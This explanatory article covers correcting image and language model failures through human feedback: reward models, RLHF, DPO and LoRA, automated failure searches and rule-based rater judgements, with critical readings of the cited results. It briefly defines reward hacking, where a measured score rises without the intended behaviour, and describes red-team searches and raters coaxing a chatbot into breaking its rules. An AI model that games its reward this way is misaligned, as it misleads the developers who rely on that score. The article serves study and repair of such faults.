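# Fixing several AI model failures at once with human feedback, and whether the fixes cause new ones

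## What it means to fix a model with human judgement

Developers of image and language models often correct particular faults in a finished model by asking people to judge its outputs and then training it further on those judgements. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion v1-4, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, for images of people at work, such as a unique scientist brainstorming new ideas in a corporate office. Some of the people were so badly drawn or so hidden that a viewer could not tell whether they were men or women, and the rest included more men than women. A developer might want to correct both faults without changing anything else the model can do, from landscapes to watercolour. The two faults give the training a definite target, but the abilities to preserve are hard to specify because nobody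 has a complete list of them.

A *failure mode* is a recurring kind of wrong output under conditions that someone can describe: distorted hands in pictures of people, say, or a chatbot's agreement with a user's false claim. A single ugly picture doesn't qualify, since it gives the developer nothing general to train against. Sagar and colleagues put the idea into a formula. They take a scoring function $m$ and a set of conditions $C$ (a profession, a place, a spelling mistake in the prompt) and count the model as failing under $C$ when

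$$m(y_{\text{human}}) - m(y) > \epsilon,$$

where $y$ is the model's output, $y_{\text{human}}$ is the output a person would expect, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Much of the human judgement sits in the choice of $m$ and $\epsilon$. Two developers who score the same pictures differently will find different failures in them.

A *targeted failure* is a failure mode that the developers have chosen to reduce. Sagar and colleagues count one as reduced when the average gap between expected and actual score, under the chosen conditions, is smaller after training than before. The test covers only those conditions, so a model could pass it even if it had lost the ability to draw horses. Such a loss is a *regression*, meaning a behaviour that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it. Sagar and colleagues warn that work on one failure mode may increase another. A *round* is one full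 pass of collecting judgements on the current model, training on them and evaluating the result, however long the training takes.

### How the models produce output

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, training starts from a real image. The training program picks a step number $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000 and mixes random noise into the image, very little when $t$ is small and almost nothing but noise when $t$ is large. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number, and has to predict the noise $\epsilon$ (here a grid of random values, no longer a tolerance). Training then reduces the squared error

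$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2 .$$

To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise at step 1,000, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, adds a small amount of fresh noise, and repeats this down to step 1, where it adds none. A text-to-image model also takes the user's prompt as input. Many current systems run the whole procedure on a compressed version of the image. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) explains that this reduces the computation needed for training and makes generation faster.

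The error term does not include the number of fingers on a hand or the share of women among engineers. If most of the engineers in the training pictures are men, a model that reproduces that proportion scores well on the only measure used in training. In *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025) attribute several familiar faults to this limitation, including wrong object counts, stereotypes and blurry results.

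Language models have a similar gap between what they learn and what users want. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, trains the model only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model straight from pretraining, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar, much as a badly scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

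### From judgements to a changed model

The simplest remedy is *supervised fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of the outputs people want. The training objective can stay the same (predicting the next token for text, or the noise for images), with only the data changing. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to users' prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Sagar and colleagues chose a fault to correct in their image model, then assembled images with equal numbers of men and women, which were generated by another model, DALL·E 3, rather than made by people.

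Good examples are hard to produce. Few people can paint a convincing hand, but almost anyone can see which of two hands is wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that for text, too, comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers. Comparisons also show what to avoid, which good examples alone don't. *Human feedback* means people's ratings, comparisons, marks or corrections of model outputs when developers use them for training.

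A person cannot sit beside the computer and rate millions of outputs, so developers train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human judgements. It takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, $r$. The usual way to connect that number to comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters see outputs $w$ and $l$ for the same prompt, the probability that they prefer $w$ is

$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

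Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by reducing $-\log \sigma(r(w) - r(l))$ over all the recorded pairs. A pair adds about 0.13 to this loss if the reward model ranks it correctly by two points, and about 2.13 if it ranks it wrongly by two points. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields up to 36 pairs per ranking.

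The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The score also doesn't record why a picture lost. It is lower whether the problem was the hands or the colours.

With the reward model in place, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the original model to score well on it. The model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The quantity to maximize is

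$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{new model} \,\Vert\, \text{starting model}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the new model's outputs. The second is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the new model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. For example, suppose an answer gets a reward of 3, the new model produces it four times as often as the starting model did, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The penalty is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, which leaves the answer with a net value of about 2.31.

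Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it learned from, and without the penalty the trained model may drift to outputs where the scores are meaningless. It may also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The drift can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the measured score rises without the behaviour it was meant to measure. The penalty helps to keep a model near where it began, but it penalises welcome and unwelcome changes alike. It is also averaged over the prompts used in training, so it doesn't measure changes on prompts unlike those.

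A language model is rewarded for its answer as a whole. Assigning reward is harder for an image model, which produces a picture through hundreds of denoising steps. Lamba and colleagues describe the usual approach, which treats each step as a decision and gives a single reward after the last one. This makes it hard to tell whether an early or a late step caused a badly drawn hand.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the RLHF objective, that its best solution has an exact form:

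$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's probabilities, $\pi^*$ the ideal new ones, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the output. Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and by about 1.6 when $\beta$ is 2, which makes clear how $\beta$ holds the model back. The equation also runs in the other direction. Given the new and old probabilities, one can work out the reward that would have produced them, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses differences, so the constant cancels, and what remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

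$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)} \right),$$

with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training. Each update pushes $w$ up relative to $l$, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. There is no visible KL term, though *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint is still there implicitly, through the comparison with the starting model.

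All three methods leave open which of the model's weights the training may change. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$, two thin matrices. For a square $W_0$ with 12,288 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with an inner dimension (the rank) of 4 adjusts 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original, and a developer who dislikes the result can subtract $BA$ again. LoRA works with any of the training objectives above. Sagar and colleagues used it for their picture model, on the ground that it lets a model take in new knowledge while it keeps the old. That is literally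 true of the frozen weights. It need not be true of the pictures, because the layer adds $BAx$ for every input, including prompts that have nothing to do with scientists or offices.

### Reading the result of an update

In this hypothetical example, the developer of the picture model has finished one round. Human raters look at a batch of images for each of 100 new prompts, such as "three engineers at a table, in watercolour", and mark whether the batch passes on each of four behaviours. The figures in this table are invented.

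| Behaviour (invented figures) | Targeted? | Prompts passed before | Prompts passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without distorted bodies | yes | 60 | 82 |
| Men and women in similar numbers | yes | 40 | 70 |
| Right number of people and objects | no | 75 | 76 |
| Art style as requested | no | 85 | 68 |
| Average of the four | | 65 | 74 |

The target improved in each targeted row, so a developer who wanted to fix only the bodies would not need to read further.

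Several targets improve together only if the gains occur in the same updated model. Two separately tuned copies, one good at bodies and the other at balance, would not give the developer what they wanted. Ideally, the gains also occur on the same prompts. Here the number of prompts that pass on both counts must have risen, because it was at most 40 before the update and is at least 52 afterwards. With smaller gains, both rows could rise while that number stayed flat or fell.

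Style got worse by 17 prompts, but the average still rose from 65 to 74 because the two repaired behaviours had so much room to improve. If the developer hadn't measured style, the table would have shown only improvements. Whether a fix appears to have made anything else worse always depends on what somebody thought to measure. The developer may still decide that the trade is acceptable, but that depends on how much watercolour matters to the users, which the average doesn't measure.

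In most preference training, raters are never asked about bodies or balance. In *general preference training*, they say which output is better overall, while in *targeted training* they judge a named fault. Suppose a rater sees two pictures of an engineer, one beautifully lit but with six fingers on the left hand, the other dull but anatomically correct. Many people would pick the first, and the reward model would then learn to favour pictures like it, including those with extra fingers. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT, labellers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and separately marked whether it contained particular faults, such as invented facts or harmful advice. However, the rankings used to train the reward model recorded only which answers the labellers preferred.

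The surplus of men is even harder to detect with an overall comparison. No single picture of a male engineer is wrong, since the fault exists only across many pictures. Raters who compare pictures two at a time could work for weeks without recording it, so someone has to ask them about a whole batch.

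## Finding failures and letting people choose which to fix

Raters who see pictures two at a time won't report that a model draws men too often, so a developer has to know about that fault before asking anyone to judge it. Developers can learn about some faults from users' complaints. For *FineGRAIN* (2025), researchers sorted complaints about image models into 11 broad kinds of failure and 27 narrower ones. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand for each of the 27, and people marked every picture as faulty or not. Such a list contains only what users noticed and reported. It is also weak on faults that appear only when several conditions are combined. A model may draw a scientist well in a classroom and badly in an office, and nobody has time to try every pairing by hand.

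Sagar and colleagues automated the search for failures and let people choose which ones to fix. A search program looks for conditions under which the model's output scores more than $\epsilon$ below what a person would expect. People then read a summary of what it found and pick the failures they care about, and the developers fine-tune the model on data aimed at those. The team tried this on three image classifiers, two text summarizers (BART and T5) and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4. These models are all old now, and their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. The work matters because it introduced a method that later projects have expanded.

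### Searching for conditions that break the model

The search program is a reinforcement-learning agent. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to choose actions with higher rewards. The reward is higher when the model under test does worse. For the classifiers, each action rotates a picture, darkens it and changes its colour saturation, with 125 possible combinations. For the summarizers, each action makes one of 16 edits to a text, such as adding a misspelling or changing the verb tenses.

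The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that action $a$ will bring when applied to picture or prompt $s$. In the simplest case, each try moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward $r$ that actually arrived:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

If the estimate was 20, the reward is 50 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 23. Sagar and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), in which a neural network produces the estimates, so trying one prompt also changes the estimates for similar prompts. The agent starts by choosing entirely at random. At the end of training it still chooses at random 60% of the time, which makes it less likely to settle on the first failure it finds.

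They call this wide search macroscopic. In a second, microscopic mode, the agent starts from a known point and changes the conditions in small steps, each of which reduces its reward. A developer can use this mode to learn how little darkening makes a classifier fail.

The agent found many more failures than simpler strategies did. On Stable Diffusion it found 85, while random search, the best of five alternatives, found 31. On the classifier AlexNet it found 499, while the best alternative found 44. But AlexNet's test had only 125 combinations, so the 499 must include many repeats of the same combination on different pictures. The agent had become good at making the model fail, but the totals don't show how many different failure modes it found.

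For the summary, the team turns the estimates into probabilities:

$$P(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,a_j)}}.$$

A three-dimensional plot then shows each combination as a point, coloured by its average probability and sized by how consistent that probability was. The user clicks a point to see examples of that combination's failures. The exponential exaggerates small differences, so a combination with an estimate of 52 gets about 7.4 times the probability of one at 50.

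People need to choose which failures to fix because the agent has no information about which ones matter. Sagar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's object detector that fails as often in snow as in rain. If the car will drive in a tropical city, its developers can ignore the failures in snow and work on those in rain.

### Bias and quality in Stable Diffusion

For the image generator, the conditions were words. The agent chose one of three attributes (unique, distinctive, cool), one of three professions (scientist, artist, professor) and one of three places (corporate office, research center, classroom), which makes 27 combinations. The program put the chosen words into one of 21 prompt templates, in which the person might be leading a team meeting, gardening, practicing yoga or building a robot. That gives 567 possible prompts. Stable Diffusion drew the picture, and people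 scored it for bias (in gender, skin tone, race and so on) and for quality. The agent's reward was the average product of the two scores:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum (\text{bias} \times \text{quality}).$$

Each score typically ran from 0 to 10, with −1 for an invalid picture, such as an all-black one. The team collected 1,000 human ratings across 100 search episodes. An appendix describes a survey in which 50 participants rated pictures on both scales.

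This reward has two weaknesses. The agent was supposed to find the worst and most biased pictures, but the product rises with the quality score, which works only if a 10 for quality means a very bad picture. If a 10 means a very good picture, as most raters would assume, the agent gets a higher reward for a sharp picture than for a mangled one. It is unclear from the paper which meaning applies. The raters also scored pictures one at a time, which can't reveal that a set of pictures shows too many men.

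As a cheaper substitute for people, the team tried CLIP, a model that converts both pictures and texts into vectors, arranged so that a picture and a fitting description point in similar directions. The reward is

$$R = 100\left(1 - \frac{e_{\text{prompt}} \cdot e_{\text{image}}}{\lVert e_{\text{prompt}}\rVert\,\lVert e_{\text{image}}\rVert}\right),$$

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Sagar and colleagues found that the agent learned similar preferences from CLIP and from people, and concluded that CLIP was an effective stand-in. This is plausible for garbled pictures. It is much less plausible for gender balance, because a picture of a man in a laboratory fits the word "scientist" perfectly well. If the human rewards really did resemble CLIP's, the human bias scores may not have contained much information about the surplus of men either.

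A user picked the most likely failure from the summary, and the team then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on gender-balanced DALL·E 3 pictures, made by adding male and female terms to the prompts. On the prompts of interest, the model drew 1.65 men for every woman before the update and 1.16 after it, so men fell from about 62% to about 54% of the people whose gender was clear. The number of pictures in which gender was hard to tell dropped by 43%. The authors also report better picture quality overall, but give no numbers for it.

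Both faults shrank in one updated model, but this was a favourable case. The DALL·E 3 pictures were clearer than Stable Diffusion's and balanced by design, so the same training data helped correct both faults and the two repairs didn't conflict. The two measurements also overlap, because an ambiguous picture is left out of the gender ratio until the person in it becomes recognisable.

The training pictures covered all 21 templates, so results on those templates aren't a held-out test, which uses only material that developers used neither in training nor in choosing the fix. The results don't show how many women the model would draw among engineers or judges, or whether it had become worse at drawing landscapes.

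### Where the failures moved

After each repair, Sagar and colleagues ran the search again, and the agent's favourite way of causing failure had changed.

| Model | Top failure before the fix | Top failure after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| BART | deleting a random word | repeating a random word |
| T5 | repeating a random word | removing punctuation |
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | distinct, artist, research center | distinct, scientist, corporate office |

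This table doesn't show whether the fixes made any failure worse. Suppose a summarizer fails on 60% of texts with a deleted word and on 50% of texts with a repeated word. If a fix lowers the first rate to 30% and leaves the second alone, repetition becomes the edit with the highest failure rate, although nothing has become worse. Repetition would also rank highest if its failure rate had risen to 65%, and that would be a regression. To tell the two cases apart, one needs the failure rate of every edit before and after the update. For the classifier EfficientNet, the paper reports that the new peaks were lower than the old ones, which fits the harmless explanation.

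The agent's total reward gives some indication of the overall level of failure. It fell for both summarizers, from 13,584.5 to −10,077 for BART and from 115,317 to −276,394 for T5. The drop is encouraging, but its size is hard to interpret because the totals became negative. The reward in the wide search is (1 − BLEU) × summary length, where BLEU is a similarity score, and it can't be negative if BLEU runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does.

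For AlexNet the total reward rose after the fix. The classifier reward depends on how confident the model is in its wrong answer. With $s$ for that confidence and $K$ for a constant, a wrong answer earns roughly

$$K \ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

so a mistake made with 95% confidence earns about seven times as much as one made with 60%. The rise could mean more mistakes, more confident mistakes or both. Sagar and colleagues put it down to AlexNet's low accuracy, 56.5% on ordinary test pictures against 80.9% for ResNet50 and 85.8% for EfficientNet. A weak model has failures all over the searched space, and repairing the worst spot doesn't help much with the others. When they fine-tuned T5 repeatedly, its top failure kept changing too.

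### Measuring change away from the target

To see how far a repair had disturbed everything else, the team used the *Wasserstein distance*. It treats two distributions as two heaps of earth and gives the least work needed to reshape one into the other:

$$W(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{x,y} D(x,y)\,\pi(x,y).$$

Here $\pi(x,y)$ is the amount moved from point $x$ to point $y$, and $D$ is how far apart they are. If a repair shifts 0.2 of the failure probability to a setting three steps away and changes nothing else, the distance is 0.6.

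Sagar and colleagues calculated this for the classifiers at different radii around the repaired combination. The paper's text describes one distance between the original and repaired landscapes, but its table has two values for each radius, one labelled as the pre-trained model's and the other as the fine-tuned model's. For ResNet50, these are 7.02 and 13.99 at a radius of one step, and 0.42 and 0.32 at five steps. EfficientNet's values fall from 3.40 and 8.49 to about 0.14 each. The researchers conclude that a repair mostly affects its own neighbourhood, and the pattern suggests that too.

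However, the distance has no sign, so moving probability towards a harmful failure counts the same as moving it away. The distance also covers only the conditions the agent could vary. Blurring was not one of the agent's actions, so the distance would not reflect a classifier that had become worse on blurred pictures.

When the points are words, even the distance between them is unclear, since nobody can say how many steps separate "artist" from "scientist". The authors acknowledge in an appendix that this makes the radius method unsuitable for language models and image generators, but they still give a single distance for each model's overall shift after fine-tuning: 0.00089 for BART, 0.00248 for T5 and 0.00134 for Stable Diffusion.

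The last of these makes the evidence that CLIP matches human raters look weaker. That evidence is a Wasserstein distance of 0.0011 between their reward distributions, which the authors call a close match. This distance is about four fifths of the distance between Stable Diffusion's failures before and after the repair. If both distances are on the same scale, either CLIP and the raters disagreed nearly as much as the broken and repaired models differ, or the repair hardly changed the distribution. In either case, the distances would not support both of the authors' claims.

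### How much people contributed

Sagar and colleagues write that a person gives only a few pieces of feedback after the search, "in practice, one to four", each a decision about which failure to repair. This range describes the team's own practice. They did not compare copies of a model repaired after one decision and after four, so the range doesn't show how much a third or fourth decision would add.

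It also leaves out the 1,000 ratings used in the search. A developer could avoid collecting those by using CLIP rewards instead, but might miss faults that CLIP doesn't detect. The decision in the Stable Diffusion case took little judgment, because the user picked the failure that the search had already ranked as most likely.

People did not supply the corrections either. Their ratings trained the search agent and their choice set the target, but Stable Diffusion learned from pictures that DALL·E 3 produced. No human scores were used to train the image model, and the authors warn readers not to confuse their method with RLHF. The study is good evidence that a person can steer a repair with little effort once there is a source of better outputs. It has little bearing on how many human judgements a model would need if they were the only source of correction.

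In October 2024 the same three researchers automated most of the remaining human work by having GPT-4o write the prompt templates and score the pictures. They described the method in *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024), a workshop paper on red teaming (deliberately probing a model for failures). GPT-4o's templates contained 1,310 different words, compared with 61 in the handwritten ones. It rated how inaccurately each picture matched its prompt, which again is a poor way to detect a surplus of men. The researchers expected a large model to be a reliable and balanced judge, but they report no comparison between its scores and human ones.

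The workshop paper is more useful on the choice of search method. It compares DQN with two other learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, which pick actions by sampling from a learned set of probabilities. DQN tried its most frequent combination 812 times, while the top counts for PPO and A2C were 26 and 47. Entropy, which measures how widely a search spread its attempts, was 1.67 for DQN and 5.95 for PPO. If these figures are in bits, DQN's search was about as spread out as one that divided its attempts evenly among three combinations, and PPO's as one that divided them evenly among 62. Someone who wants a list of several faults would need PPO, A2C or repeated runs of DQN. The three algorithms also did not all rank the same combination as worst, so the list people choose from depends partly on which algorithm produced it.

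The workshop paper reports the same repair results as the original, with a ratio falling from 1.65 to 1.16 and 43% fewer ambiguous pictures. However, it describes 10 passes through the training data, while the original describes four. Two separate experiments would be unlikely to produce identical figures, so the workshop paper most likely reprints the original's results and doesn't independently confirm them.

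### Larger searches and more selective repairs

The 27 combinations fit on one plot, but *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched a much larger set, made by combining 758 things to draw with 437 attributes. It generated 25 pictures for each combination it tried. Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that answers questions about images, judged the pictures, and a combination counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of the model's answers matched the prompt. If the generator fails on "dog", the program skips "jumping dog" and every longer version, which saves computing and traces each fault to its simplest form.

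In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this search found 247,430 failing combinations, and 162 of the 758 things failed even without an attribute. Newer generators had faults too. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when prompted for a pink one.

No user can click through a quarter of a million failures, so somebody has to rank or group them before people can choose. Some of the listed failures are probably the judge's mistakes. In a check by Chen and colleagues, Qwen agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. If all those disagreements counted against the generator, one that drew every attribute correctly would score about 85% on the attribute questions, not far above the cutoff. Chen and colleagues diagnose failures but don't try to fix them.

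Training a model to search for failures helped much more in one study than in another. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. It trained an auditor model to write questions and alter pictures so that the target's answer differs from the consensus of several other models. Of 20,000 attempts, 91.1% exposed a real error, against 21.4% for the same system without the training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers, and people rechecked the cases where the two models disagreed. The advantage was much smaller in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), where a trained questioner found 126 failures and the best alternative found 109, with another model as the judge. However, the trained questioner tested 11 kinds of skill that the alternatives never did.

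A developer with limited money also needs to know whether repairs aimed at discovered failures work better than extra training data in general. In one robotics experiment, they did. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) automatically grouped an indoor robot's navigation failures and collected 40,000 more training samples in the places where it had trouble, such as near featureless walls and thin objects. Failures fell from 46% to 18% of sampled runs, compared with a fall to 34% when the same number of samples was collected evenly across the building.

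Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied the original method to robot arms in *RoboMD* and varied the number of failures in the training data. The task was to lift a cube while the colours, sizes and lighting changed, and the search used recorded successes and failures instead of human ratings.

| Training data for the repair | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 67.91% |
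| One failure | 0.43 GB | 71.25% |
| Two failures | 0.86 GB | 75.83% |
| Three failures | 1.29 GB | 75.41% |
| Four failures | 1.72 GB | 80.00% |
| Five failures | 2.15 GB | 81.25% |
| Six failures | 2.58 GB | 64.76% |
| All known failures | 9.00 GB | 85.48% |
| Failures selected by the search | 1.29 GB | 92.83% |

Training on the selected failures beat training on the three-failure set by 17 points with the same amount of data, and beat training on the complete set with a seventh of the data. In this experiment, the choice of failures mattered more than their number. Training on six failures left the model worse than no repair at all. Either those six interfere with one another or the results vary a lot from run to run, and one figure per row isn't enough to tell which. The team also found it better to train on all the selected failures together than to adapt to subsets in turn. This fits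 poorly with the 2024 paper on summarizers, in which Sagar and colleagues expected fine-tuning on many kinds of edit at once to raise the search reward, which means more failure.

Training data meant to fix a model's failures can introduce new ones. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on what their auditor had found, without human labels, scores rose on all 16 benchmarks they report, though eight of those gains came from separately tuned copies of one model. In a smaller test, that model got worse at reading diagrams as more newly generated pictures were added, probably because the image generator draws diagrams badly. Developers who train on another model's pictures, as the Stable Diffusion team did with DALL·E 3, run the same kind of risk.

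Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, tried to avoid it for image classifiers. They warn that earlier repairs could harm performance on pictures the classifier used to get right. Their method edits existing training pictures, changing only the attribute that causes the failure, such as hair colour. A vision-language model then discards any edit that didn't make the intended change or that changed the correct label. They say that their repairs introduce no new bugs, but they evaluate the repaired classifier on the same validation pictures they used to find its faults, so they would miss a new fault that appears only on other pictures.

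*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a filter of this kind to language models that carry out tasks. Automated verifiers score every attempt on four measures, including security and usefulness, and an attempt that falls short on any measure counts as a failure to repair. The current model generates several corrected versions, and the verifiers score each one on all four measures before any enters the training data. The filter can therefore reject a correction that makes the model safe but useless, as long as usefulness is one of the measures.

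## Turning a judgement about one fault into a training signal

To repair a chosen failure, developers need a training signal that improves as the failure becomes rarer. A general preference between two outputs is often a poor signal. Suppose a user with a cold asks a chatbot whether antibiotics will help. One answer is "No. Colds are viral." The other offers sympathy, promises that a short course of antibiotics will cure the cold, and recommends rest. A rater asked which answer is better might choose the second because it is friendlier, even though its claim about antibiotics is false and the curt answer is accurate.

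A rater who doesn't know much medicine may well prefer a long, friendly answer containing a false claim to a curt, accurate one, and the reward model may then learn to favour sympathy, length or the false claim itself. A better-informed rater would pick the curt answer, but the reward model might learn only that short answers are better. From thousands of other pairs, it could learn to separate accuracy from tone, provided raters consistently penalised false claims.

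Raters penalise factual errors only weakly when they score overall quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, while another group marked each text for ten kinds of error. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

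Asking raters whether the answer contains a false claim helps, but tone can influence that judgement too. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found in their own checks, and missed more when the text was assertive. A rater who believes the friendly answer about antibiotics will mark it as accurate, even when asked only about false claims.

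### Judging one rule at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduces 23 short rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that can search the web. One rule is "Do not offer financial advice." Each paid rater received one rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and then marked whether the model had broken it.

The team trained a reward model on these marks. It takes a conversation and a rule as input and predicts whether the rater reported a violation, with the loss

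$$-\log p(\text{rater's answer}).$$

If the model predicts a violation with probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when the rater reported one and 2.30 when the rater didn't. Because the rule's text is part of the input, one reward model can handle all the rules. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined the average rule score with the score from a separate model of general preference.

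When the team trained on preference alone, without the rule scores, raters liked the answers much more but could also get the model to break its rules more often. The finished system generates eight candidate answers and shows the one with the best combined score. When raters tried to make it break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

Despite that average, Sparrow did not improve on the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The team had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being, and also suspects that Sparrow's web searches sometimes turned up convincing support for a bad answer. Many of the people who supplied the general preferences had never worked with the rules, so they may also have favored answers that broke them.

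Glaese and colleagues also compared specific harm rules with a single general question about harm. Two raters independently marked each of 1,078 conversations both ways. They agreed more on whether the model had broken any specific rule (0.53, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement) than on the general question (0.37).

A classifier trained on specific rules also detected violations better. Given a conversation with a violation and one without, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier. With half the training data, the classifier trained on rules scored 81%. However, the two classifiers also used different training methods, so the rules may not account for the whole gap. Asking about harm in general had the advantage of revealing unexpected problems. In 19 of 566 conversations, raters looking for any kind of harm found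 one that the rules didn't cover.

None of this training addresses a bias that is spread over many conversations. A chatbot can obey a rule against stereotypes in every answer and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. The team measured such biases with automatic tests, on a scale where 0 means that stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers balance and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. Reinforcement learning reduced most of the faults it targeted but made these biases worse. The score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, a test of how models interpret pronouns, and the average rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on ambiguous questions in another test, BBQ. The trained model was less likely to answer that it didn't know, and its guesses leaned towards stereotypes.

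### Marking the faulty words

A judgement that a rule was broken applies to a whole conversation, so the reward doesn't identify which sentence broke it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to check answers that a small language model had written from a set of reference passages. The workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or that the passages didn't support. They also noted information missing from the answer as a whole. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence or clause contained one, so the researchers used those larger units.

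They trained one reward model for each kind of error. The irrelevance model gives each clause +1 if it predicts no error and −1 otherwise, and the factual model does the same for each sentence. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k,j\,:\,T_j^k = t} w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position where segment $j$ ends. The last term is the KL penalty for the current token $a_t$, given the preceding text $s_t$. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose a sentence contains two relevant clauses and a false claim. Before the KL penalty, the reward is 0.3 at the end of the first clause and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at the end of the sentence. The training algorithm therefore gets separate information about relevance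 and accuracy, roughly where each applies.

The same workers also compared pairs of answers, and the team used these comparisons to train an ordinary preference model. It predicted the preferred answer in 57.2% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The completeness model, which also compares pairs, reached 70.9%. The factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but that figure isn't directly comparable, because most sentences may contain no error, in which case a model that always predicted "no error" would score above 50%.

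Human evaluators then marked errors in 200 test answers from each trained model. Ordinary preference training reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence compared with the model before RLHF. Training on the separate rewards produced fewer errors than preference training in both categories. When evaluators compared the two models' answers for overall quality, they favoured the model trained on separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. With only 200 examples, that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that training on marked errors reduces those errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that people prefer the resulting answers.

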